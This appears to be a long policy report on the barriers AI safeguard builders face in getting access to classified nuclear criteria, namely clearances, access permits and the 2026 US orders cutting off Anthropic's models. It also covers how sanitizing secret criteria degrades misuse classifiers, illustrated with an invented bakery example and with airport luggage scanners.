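Before a company can be cleared, three of its officials need personal clearances: the senior manager, the facility security officer and the official responsible for insider threats. One employee, who must be a US citizen, may hold both security posts. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the senior manager to hold a clearance as high as the company's and to stay fully informed about its classified work. The company may formally exclude some other executives from all classified information. Those executives don't need to be investigated, but they cannot know about part of the company's work.

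The Energy Department calls its clearances Q and L. A Q clearance requires the same kind of investigation as a Top Secret clearance and covers Restricted Data at every level. An L clearance requires the same investigation as a Secret clearance but covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level. An engineer with an L clearance may therefore read ordinary Secret documents but not Secret Restricted Data. Access to details of weapon design normally requires a Q clearance.

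Most of the department's contractors seem to need clearance at the Top Secret level. In the last three months of 2025, officials decided 2,741 initial contractor cases at that level and 410 at the Secret level, according to ISOO's minutes. The average wait for the fastest 90% of cases reached 187 days in one month of 2025 at the Top Secret level, and 110 days at the Secret level.

DCSA's latest figures for defense contractors are worse, though they count all cases. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reports that an initial Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days, with 20 spent starting the case, 97 on the investigation and 126 on the decision. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 117 for the decision. Hiring more investigators would not solve the problem, because the decision takes even longer than the investigation.

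These averages are not comparable with most older figures. Until mid-2026 the government usually reported only the fastest 90% of cases, a method that dates from a 2004 law. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that the new method gives longer but more accurate times. Even by the old method, government-wide cases for the most sensitive positions recently took 148 days, nearly double the target of 75. The underlying data may also be poor. A separate GAO report describes an earlier review that found several intelligence organizations had not recorded or reported their processing times accurately.

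An official told the March meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. This suggests that most builders who get as far as an investigation are delayed rather than excluded. The checks may still be strict, since people who expect to fail have little reason to apply.

According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80% of people who go through government vetting start work after a preliminary check, before the full process ends, though only around half of agencies supplied data. Starting work does not in itself give them access to classified material. A new hire at an AI company could work on ordinary code for months while waiting for access to the classified material they were hired to use.

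Companies can save time by hiring people who already have clearances. Within the Pentagon's system, officials take up to two days to approve a vetted worker's move to another organization. This favors companies that can afford to recruit from weapons laboratories and defense contractors over those that want to train their own safety researchers.

The government keeps vetting people after it clears them. It used to reinvestigate them every few years but now runs automated record checks continuously. About 984,000 of the enrollments in DCSA's system come from industry, and ExecutiveGov reports that the Energy Department has enrolled nearly 121,000 cleared employees in such systems. An alert can keep someone from moving to a new project until officials resolve it, and industry representatives say they have no reliable estimate of how long that takes.

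### Rooms and computers

A facility clearance does not by itself allow a company to store secrets. Some of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities hold none, and their staff read secrets at other sites. An AI company could use this arrangement to send a few engineers to a government laboratory without building its own secure space, but the engineers would have to leave their notes there. DCSA set up a center in 2019 to take some oversight work from its regional offices, but participants in all 12 focus groups that GAO held with regional staff said that the center had too few people and that industry was dissatisfied with it.

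A company that wants to keep secret documents on its own premises needs approved storage. This became somewhat easier in January 2026, when DCSA began letting contractors approve their own open storage areas, which are rooms secure enough for secret material to be left out of a safe. Other rooms take much longer. Industry representatives said in March that a backlog at a single accrediting organization had led to waits of 12 to 18 months. They were discussing protection against eavesdropping on the stray signals that electronic equipment gives off, so the figure may not be typical of every kind of secure room. Even small purchases can be delayed. One contractor told the committee that it had spent more than a year trying to get the account code it needed to buy an approved safe.

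Every computer system that handles classified information needs its own authorization. About 4,550 such systems are active, and DCSA takes an average of 64 days to assess one, well within its 90-day limit. A company starting with no cleared staff and no secure room could still wait more than a year before its engineers can open a classified file at their own desks. By then, the company may have replaced the model they meant to protect.

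Congress has authorized a pilot program called "Classified Infrastructure as a Service", which could help small defense contractors and universities by letting them do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems instead of building their own. A study made more than 170 recommendations for speeding up security, and a Pentagon official expected such services to resolve up to 70% of the issues it covered. That forecast comes from a department that is promoting the idea. The service also would not provide a sponsor or clear anyone's staff.

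Public cost figures mostly cover what the government spends. DCSA spent $163.2 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025. The March minutes give one indication of what delays cost contractors. An Air Force pilot program cut the time needed to give people access to certain intelligence secrets by 60% to 80%, which recovered about $100 million a year in billable working time. A large contractor can put employees who are waiting for access on other projects, but a ten-person start-up may have no other work for them.

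### Needing a contract to get a clearance

A company normally needs a government requirement to get a clearance, but it may need secret information to convince an agency that its work is worth paying for. Sponsorship at the bidding stage helps only if an agency has already decided to seek bids. If the agency then gives the contract to someone else, the clearance ends, according to a federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. A start-up therefore can't get a clearance in advance and keep it until a suitable project comes along.

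Suppose a start-up has a better way to build misuse classifiers and wants to use it to detect nuclear weapons misuse. It has to persuade officials that the method would work on classified examples the start-up has never seen, while competing with contractors who may already have read them. It could become a subcontractor to one of those contractors, which could sponsor it for a clearance. But an uncleared AI developer cannot take on a classified government project and leave the classified part to a specialist firm, because a company with a government contract needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractor's, even if only the subcontractor will see classified information.

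Universities have sponsors more often, because many do government research, but DCSA assesses them like ordinary companies. In March, industry representatives asked DCSA to design a process that fits how universities are run. They noted in their slides that DCSA was "aware" of the problem.

Nonprofit evaluators, who test models on behalf of the public or at a developer's request, have no government requirement to meet, and therefore no sponsor, unless an agency wants their work. A cleared AI company might be able to sponsor an evaluator as its subcontractor on a government project, but the evaluator's access would then depend on the company it was judging. Several evaluators could also seek a sponsor together, but they would first have to set up a legal entity, because a joint venture that exists only as a contract is not eligible.

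### The access permit

A related problem arose in the 1950s, when companies could not judge whether to invest in nuclear power without seeing secret technical information. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that then ran the US nuclear program, offered them permits to see it. The Energy Department has kept the permit program, and its current terms are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*.

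A company can apply for a permit itself, without a government contract, which is the main difference from a facility clearance. For most Confidential data, it only has to show a potential use in its business. For Secret data, it has to show a need and explain in detail which project the data would serve. Individual applicants must be US citizens, and corporations must be organized under US law. The rule excludes organizations controlled by certain foreign countries or their citizens.

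Permit holders can see Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy, including reactor physics, fuel, chemical separation and, on stricter terms, uranium enrichment. Some categories date from abandoned programs, such as nuclear ramjets. The permits never cover Top Secret information or the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons.

A permit lasts two years and doesn't replace personal clearances. The department assigns an office to process those clearances, review the company's plans for protecting the data and tell the company where to find what it needs. The company pays for these services. It also gives up certain legal claims, including claims for damages if the government puts a secrecy order on one of its patent applications. In return, the department waives its rights to inventions that result from the access.

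Companies that want enrichment data have to give back much more. They must:

- license their resulting patents to the government, and to others at its request, for a reasonable royalty;
- share their own technical data on similar terms;
- report on their work every quarter and let officials inspect their equipment;
- pay $25,000 for the more detailed category of data, with an exception for firms that only provide services to another permit holder.

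The government thus gave companies access because it wanted an industry to develop, and it got some of their results in exchange. A similar bargain for AI safeguards might give a company secret criteria if it agreed to share its methods and test results with officials. The company would have a business use for the criteria even if no agency bought its product.

Today's permits would be of limited use for this. The Confidential data on nuclear technology could help a builder distinguish ordinary reactor work from something more worrying, and "potential use" is easy to show. But the enrichment category is for companies that might enrich uranium, make the equipment or use centrifuges, and for firms that serve them, so most AI developers wouldn't qualify. Officials may waive the permit rules where the law allows and the risk to national security is acceptable, but they seem unlikely to extend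 a program for civil uses to weapon design. A new program for safeguard builders would be more straightforward.

The permits still exist, and companies apply for them with the Department of Energy's *Application for Access Permit* (2024). The department also included the permit rules in its plan for expiration dates. It withdrew the July 2026 version after objections, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that an identical proposal was still pending.

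### Programs for critical infrastructure

The Department of Homeland Security runs a later program for companies that operate critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The industrial security rule treats it separately from ordinary facility clearances. These companies need secret warnings about threats to their systems even if they sell nothing to the government, so running essential services can justify access that would otherwise depend on a contract. The access permit similarly depends on what a company does.

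An AI developer could argue that it deserves the same treatment because its model might help someone cause a disaster. But a power company can act on many warnings without learning much about how an attack works, for example by blocking an internet address. A developer that wants to know which answers would help a weapons designer needs information about the weapon itself. Officials could reasonably be more cautious about sharing that information, even if they accept that the developer deserves help just as much.

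### What cleared staff cannot share

An engineer with a Q clearance might visit a weapons laboratory and learn that their company's misuse classifier does not cover an important subject. The engineer cannot tell uncleared colleagues why the design has to change. If the engineer changes it without giving a reason, a colleague may notice that the false positive rate has gone up and reverse the change. The engineer may need official approval even for the wording of an unexplained request to block the subject.

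Secret findings also can't go into an ordinary code base. A comment that explains a new rule, or a test example copied from a secret document, would put secret information on an unclassified system, which security officials call a spill. Software teams copy their code to many laptops, servers and backups, so a single sentence could spread the secret to all of them. The agency that owns the information decides whether the company may clean a drive or has to destroy it. Methods for cleaning modern solid-state drives were still in dispute at the Pentagon in March 2026, though the Energy Department had settled its own procedures.

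A misuse classifier trained directly on secret examples could itself be secret. The company could then run it only on approved systems, but its customers' conversations pass through ordinary ones. A company can put its model on an approved system, as Anthropic did when it put Claude in a Top Secret cloud for the NNSA, but someone still has to turn the findings into a form that developers without clearance may use.

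The split also makes a safeguard harder to maintain. If officials end a company's facility clearance, for instance because its contract has finished, the company must return its secret documents or dispose of them as instructed. It may then have a rule that works but no record of the reasons for it. An engineer who later wants to relax the rule because it blocks too many students would have no way to tell whether that is safe.

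### Why the government keeps the barriers

According to GAO, DCSA reviewed thousands of incidents in 2023 that probably involved foreign attempts to illegally get classified information and technology from contractors. The threats GAO lists include cyberattacks, insiders and the exploitation of academia and business relationships. GAO's figures don't show how many attempts succeeded or how much damage they did.

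Companies also make mistakes after they are cleared. In fiscal 2025, DCSA recorded 815 security violations at cleared facilities, or about one for every 15 facilities, and more than 1,000 unresolved weaknesses. A violation is a failure that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of secrets, whether or not anything leaked. Each additional company the government clears therefore probably adds some risk.

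Locks and approved computers do little to stop an insider from doing harm, because the insider is allowed to use them. This is the main argument for investigating people before they get access, checking them afterwards and limiting what each can read. The Performance Accountability Council says continuous vetting regularly finds useful information that nobody had reported. The council doesn't say how often that information points to a spy or a leaker, and much of it may concern ordinary personal problems.

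DCSA's limited capacity helps explain why it doesn't clear companies that only hope for a contract. In fiscal 2025 it had 479 industrial security staff, including 329 in the field, who each covered about 38 facilities. Clearing a company with no secret work would add to this load without benefiting the government. But an evaluator that checks a nuclear safeguard could benefit the government without having a contract, and officials can't take that into account under the ordinary rule. The risk of espionage is a good reason to investigate the evaluator's staff and funders, but not to prevent the evaluator from requesting that investigation.

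## How access is refused or withdrawn

Builders can lose access they already have. Two US government orders aimed at Anthropic in 2026 also affected people working on defenses. In February, after a dispute over military contracts, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, which put the company's joint work with the NNSA in doubt. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the company's two newest models, and security teams that used the models to protect computer networks lost access overnight.

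### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter suspended all access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The government was concerned about a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

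HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the letter did not bar.

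The Commerce Department imposed the license requirement in an "is informed" letter to a single company. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the department gave. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation for cases where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of nationality or occupation, as this letter did.

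### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied partly on the deemed export rule, which applies to foreign persons inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a release to a foreign person counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the rule covers an engineer on a work visa but not a colleague of the same nationality who holds a green card.

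Someone who chats with a model probably does not receive a release of technology, because the user gets answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department's export bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Under the 2011 opinion, cloud providers needed no deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who could reach controlled data on their networks, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

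The department could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. This argument is unpersuasive, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, because the rules do not treat sharing the version of a program that runs on a computer as a deemed export, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

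The law is less favorable to the people who build safeguards. An engineer who retrains a model to refuse dangerous requests may work directly with its weights, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the clearest case of controlled technology. An order limited to weights would not have affected ordinary customers, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but it would still have applied to the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that it could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

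On June 23, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. The *Progressive* case ended similarly, and lawyers still argue about it.

### Defenders without the model

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret US government networks, was among the users who lost access. The day before the letter, Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool got into nearly all of the government's secret systems within hours, and attributed the claim to the agency's head. A US official later confirmed that one of Anthropic's models had found weaknesses in secret systems during tests, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official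 says* (2026). An agency can repair such weaknesses if it finds them before attackers do.

Accounts differ on why the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* lists the agency among those affected by the export order. A week earlier, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) had linked the loss to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In both accounts, the loss was unrelated to how the agency was using the model.

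More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to withdraw the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". That weakens both the case for the order and the complaint about lost defenses, because attackers and defenders could use other models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov/FCW that the controls restricted only organizations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". Jenkins sells to such organizations, and nobody has shown how many attacks the models would have prevented in the weeks they were off. Still, a security team mid-audit would have had to change tools without warning.

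### A return in stages

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter ended the license requirement on Mythos 5 for the organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. About 100 organizations regained access to the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

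Anthropic spent those two weeks working on a repair, and throughout, its foreign staff, who might have helped, needed a license to use the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained an improved misuse classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

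The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and users around the world regained access the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

While the order was in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did this to comply. Sorting users by citizenship or nationality would be a large job. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company would have to check people who log in directly and also internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model.

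If Anthropic can do this before another such order comes, it could cut off only foreigners and keep serving Americans, so most US defenders would keep their tools. But the order might also last longer. Rozenshtein thought in June that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. A ban that fell only on foreign staff and customers would put less pressure on the government to settle quickly.

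### A safeguards team of 20

Suppose a safeguards team has 20 members: 10 US citizens, 4 permanent residents and 6 other foreign nationals. These numbers are invented, because AI companies rarely publish their researchers' nationalities. An order like the one in June would exclude the 6 other foreign nationals. A citizens-only rule would also exclude the 4 permanent residents, for a total of 10. Projects that need secret information have close to the same effect as a citizens-only rule, because the government normally gives clearances only to citizens.

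Knowledge on such a team is unevenly spread, so the remaining 10 people could not do all the same work at half the speed. Suppose that only three of the 20 understand how one misuse classifier works, and that their nationalities are a random draw from the team. If all three had to leave, nobody on the team would know why the classifier flags particular content. Under the June order, the team has a 68% chance of losing at least one of the three and about a 2% chance of losing them all. Under a citizens-only rule, these chances rise to 89% and 11%.

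The team could hire citizens to fill the gaps. If the work required a Top Secret clearance, each new hire without one would wait about eight months, based on current averages. A large developer could move people from other teams in the meantime, but a nonprofit evaluator with five staff might have to end the project after losing one person to the rules.

Some of the excluded people might also leave the United States permanently. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. The order lasted less than three weeks, which is probably too short to make many people leave. A permanent rule would test the prediction better and, if Marcus is right, do more harm.

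### For and against control by nationality

Foreign intelligence services try to steal American technology, and they can pressure their countries' citizens, especially those with family at home. A nationality rule is quick to apply because officials only have to check a passport, whereas they cannot see whether an engineer intends to pass something on. The government said it needed to act quickly. According to Rozenshtein's summary of an account by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the export order was a reluctant last resort after the company refused. Anthropic disputes that the weakness was serious and said that other companies' public models could do the same things.

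Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, had not formally reviewed this order, and said the rules did not require them to. The Energy Department, which knows the most about nuclear safeguards, therefore had no guaranteed chance to object that the order might disrupt work on such safeguards.

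Nationality is a crude measure of risk, even by the government's own standards. The order barred a British official with the UK's highest security clearance, but it did not restrict a permanent resident from China or any American employee who meant to sell secrets. The government's existing clearance system distinguishes risks better because it investigates individuals, though nobody can complete such an investigation in 90 minutes.

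Members of Congress complained mainly about the procedure. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute, noted that the order came before the government could have started the secret testing process it had announced ten days earlier. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that voluntary process.

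Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that a company that keeps advertising its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually. This is a fair criticism of the company's publicity, since Anthropic had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release, but it doesn't explain why the restriction should depend on a user's nationality.

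### Allied governments' testers

In the weeks before the release, the UK government's AI Security Institute had helped red team Fable 5's safeguards. The order had no exception for allies, so British testers who were not also US citizens or permanent residents would have needed a license to try the model again. The first exemptions, on June 26, went to a set of US organizations. CAISI is the only government tester that Anthropic names as having checked the repaired safeguards, and it belongs to the department that had issued the order. The British testers' earlier work would have made them a useful second opinion from outside that department.

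Allied politicians treated the order as a warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it before a G7 meeting as a reason not to rely too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI, a news site. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees in *The Anthropic episode* with those who saw the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis thinks it may have answered a real security concern or may have been misguided, but doesn't think it targeted allies. The worldwide shutdown fits that reading, since Americans lost access to the models too. Even if the order wasn't aimed at allies, a British tester who loses access can't test the models.

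### The break in February

The earlier dispute concerned how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to require AI companies to permit "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. The company refused on February 26.

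The next day Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". The formal decision, made on March 3, excludes Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, including those that contractors run for it. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* describes the designation as a penalty usually reserved for companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei.

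The Pentagon argued that terms like "mass surveillance" have many gray areas, and that it could not negotiate individual cases with a supplier. It has its own standards for deciding how to use what it buys. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Neither side's arguments about autonomous weapons are evidence of whether Anthropic's nuclear safeguard worked.

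Courts have so far disagreed about the penalty. A federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26. The injunction blocked the order to end all government use and parts of the designation, according to Nextgov/FCW, and the government appealed. A separate case went to the federal appeals court in Washington because the Pentagon had also acted under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. That court refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, and on September 25 it upheld the Pentagon's decision two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a national security risk.

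On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. On November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample for a prediction. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

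### What happened to the nuclear work

The Pentagon's designation did not directly apply to the NNSA's project with Anthropic, because the NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, but Trump's order covered every agency. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying in March that the Energy Department "is reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". It is still unclear whether the joint work on the nuclear safeguard stopped, resumed or moved to another company.

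Some evidence points against a complete break. The California injunction removed, at least temporarily, the legal obligation to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic also says it spent ten weeks in the spring working with the Commerce Department, the Treasury and national security agencies on a new policy for testing AI models. But an injunction against a ban does not oblige an agency to continue a partnership, and NNSA officials might reasonably have avoided a company that the president had publicly attacked.

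On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, which makes it an obvious candidate to take over such work. But the agreement covers the military's own use of AI and doesn't indicate that OpenAI took on the nuclear project. The NNSA could offer its warning signs to another developer, but that developer would have to test them on its own model and its users' conversations.

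The main tool, the nuclear misuse classifier, probably survived because the partners had already built it. Anthropic listed it among its "past projects" with the Energy Department before the dispute. A company can keep running a finished classifier without its partner's help, but keeping it accurate is harder. New models give more detailed answers and users find new ways to phrase questions, so the warning signs have to be revised and the revisions checked against classified information. If the NNSA ended the project, even Anthropic employees with clearances would no longer have a need to know and could not consult that information.

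The order also threatened a less formal source of help, feedback from scientists who used Claude. The model was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Some of them would have been well placed to notice when Claude refused ordinary physics questions or answered something it should not have. If the laboratory stopped using Claude, Anthropic would lose their feedback.

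## Rewriting secret criteria so that uncleared builders can use them

Most safeguard engineers will never hold a clearance, and those who do can lose access for reasons unrelated to their work. Officials who want these engineers' help can rewrite the secret criteria so that people without clearance may read them. This is usually called sanitizing, and the NNSA did it to produce its list of nuclear warning signs for Anthropic. Engineers work only from what remains, so a careless rewrite can ruin the safeguard they build.

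### From a secret document to a usable one

An official drafts the criteria and checks each statement against a classification guide, which lists which facts about a subject are secret and at what level. A good guide separates secret facts from related facts that are not secret, for example by letting officials mention that a limit exists but not its value. If the guide is vague, a cautious official will cut too much, because nobody gets into trouble for leaving out a harmless sentence. Many guides are poor, so this probably happens often.

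The official then removes the specifics, replacing a number with a range or a word like "large" and a named material with a family of materials, and cutting the explanation. For example, *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) describes the government's requirements for airport luggage scanners but leaves out some details "because they are SSI or Classified". (SSI, sensitive security information, is a restricted category for transport security that is not legally classified.) A scanner must detect each category of explosive at a rate above *x*, its average across the categories must be above *y*, and its false alarm rate must be below *z*. Readers learn that *y* is higher than *x*, but not the value of any of the three numbers.

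Next, a reviewer checks the draft sentence by sentence and then as a whole, because harmless statements can become secret together. The Energy Department does this for nuclear weapons information. These reviews can be slow. The Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) describes department analysts who checked by hand every sign of a cyberattack that the department wanted to share with companies under that program. They checked for relevance and privacy, and the recipients were cleared. A review that also had to make the material safe for uncleared readers would take longer.

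Officials also have to choose a marking for the rewritten criteria. They can publish them, treat them as controlled but unclassified, or keep them classified at a lower level. If they publish them, anyone can build from them, including a student or a foreign safety group, but attackers can read them too. If they treat them as controlled but unclassified, officials decide who receives them. Security Magazine reports that in 2023 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered larger airports to screen their workers for explosives, but the exact requirements are not public. Airports can read the requirements, but an inventor with a better screening method has to get them from an approved recipient.

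### A secret bread recipe

The following example is invented and harmless. A bakery sells a famous loaf and runs a chatbot that answers baking questions. The loaf's secret recipe combines three things: a rye starter, a spoonful of roasted malt, and a rest of 20 to 24 hours in the refrigerator. Plenty of bakers do one or two of these, but only this loaf needs all three. The bakery wants to stop rivals from using the chatbot to copy the loaf, so it hires a contractor to build a filter, but it doesn't want to tell the contractor the recipe.

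The chatbot receives 1,000 messages, 10 of them from people who are getting close to the recipe. A filter with the full rule looks for all three features together. It catches 9 of the 10 and misses one that uses an unusual word for malt. It also flags 5 harmless messages.

The bakery could sanitize the rule broadly, by telling the contractor to flag anything about rye or long rests, or narrowly, by telling the contractor to flag requests that mention the famous loaf by name. The narrow version gives away nothing about the recipe.

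| Rule | Concerning messages caught, out of 10 | Harmless messages flagged, out of 990 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full secret rule | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| Broad sanitized rule | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Narrow sanitized rule | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The broad rule has the best detection rate, so a bakery that worried only about leaks would choose it, but it would also refuse to help a fifth of its innocent customers. The narrow rule misses five messages, which is harder to notice. Half its flags are correct, which is not much worse than the full rule, and it annoys no more customers than the full rule does. Someone who reads only the flagged messages would never see the five it missed and would think the filter was working well.

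Real misuse is much rarer than one message in a hundred, which widens the gap between the rules. If the same 10 messages were among 100,000, the full rule would flag about 505 harmless ones and the broad rule about 20,200. The bakery could perhaps read through the first set, but not the second.

The bakery can recover some of the loss by using the broad rule as a first stage. The contractor's filter picks out 210 messages, and an employee who knows the recipe checks those by hand. The employee still finds the 9 messages that the full rule would have caught, but reads 210 messages instead of 1,000. An AI company that did this would have to show users' conversations to people who know the secret, which Anthropic and the NNSA avoided to protect users' privacy.

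### What disappears in the rewriting

An exact threshold is the easiest detail to remove. If "20 to 24 hours" becomes "a long rest", the contractor has to guess, and might set the filter at 12 hours, which flags everyone who leaves dough overnight, or at 30, which misses nearly everyone copying the loaf. The finished safeguard's errors then cluster on one side of the true limit. Harmless users who get flagged will complain, but the builder can't tell whether moving the threshold would only stop those flags or also let dangerous requests through.

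Combinations are harder to keep in the rewritten criteria because the combination may be the only secret. A reviewer might approve "rye starter", "roasted malt" and "long rest" as separate warning signs on separate lists. The filter then flags anyone with one of them, which is how a rule ends up with 200 false positives. It may also miss a rival who asks about rye on Monday and malt on Tuesday, since neither message looks unusual alone and nobody told the builder to connect them.

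Officials often remove the reason behind a rule because the reason can reveal more than the rule does. Suppose malt matters because it darkens the crust. A builder who doesn't know this won't watch for other ingredients that darken a crust, so the filter will catch the word "malt" and miss every substitute. It will do well in tests that use the list's wording, but worse when real users phrase things their own way.

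Losing hard borderline examples probably hurts builders more than losing anything else. Almost any filter can separate an unrelated question from a direct request for secret information. The difficult messages are those an expert would have to think about, and for a real hazard these are by definition close to the secret. Without them, a safeguard can get excellent test scores just because every test case was easy.

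AI models have trouble with borderline cases even in fields with a lot of public material. *CyberDualEval* (2026) takes 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities and splits each into three phases, from analyzing the flaw to writing a working attack. It scores how much a model's answer reduces the effort still needed for unauthorized misuse. The models tested, both closed and open-weight, did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. Their training data surely included a lot about computer security, so general knowledge of a subject does not seem to be enough to make this distinction.

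Finally, sanitized criteria go out of date. An official who learns of a new danger has to draft, review and mark a new version before builders hear about it. Meanwhile, the safeguard still catches old kinds of requests, so its test results stay good even as it misses more of the new ones. The supply of criteria may also stop. According to The Washington Times (2024), the number of signs of cyberattacks shared through one US program fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022 because an important federal agency withdrew over unspecified security concerns. The numbers later recovered, but CyberScoop reports that a single private partner supplied 83% of the program's federal collection and 89% of its public collection in 2024, so sharing could fall sharply again if that partner leaves.

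### Luggage scanners and substitute explosives

Airport security has dealt with secret detection criteria for decades. The luggage scanners that Martz and Crawford describe X-ray a bag from many angles, estimate the density of each object inside, and raise an alarm if an object resembles an explosive. Many ordinary objects have densities similar to those of explosives, so most alarms are false. An officer then looks at the image and can dismiss the alarm. If the officer can't clear the bag, colleagues inspect it by hand. Like the bakery's two-stage filter, this system applies a broad rule followed by human checks, which require more staff.

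A scanner has to pass a test at a government laboratory before its manufacturer can sell it. The laboratory keeps two fixed sets of bags, one with a threat in every bag and one with none, and never lets them leave the building. This protects the test, but a company can't use the bags to find out why its scanner failed. The bags also contain nothing fragile, perishable or valuable, so they are unlike real luggage. Martz and Crawford write that their committee heard no evidence that scanners detect threats as well in airports as in the laboratory.

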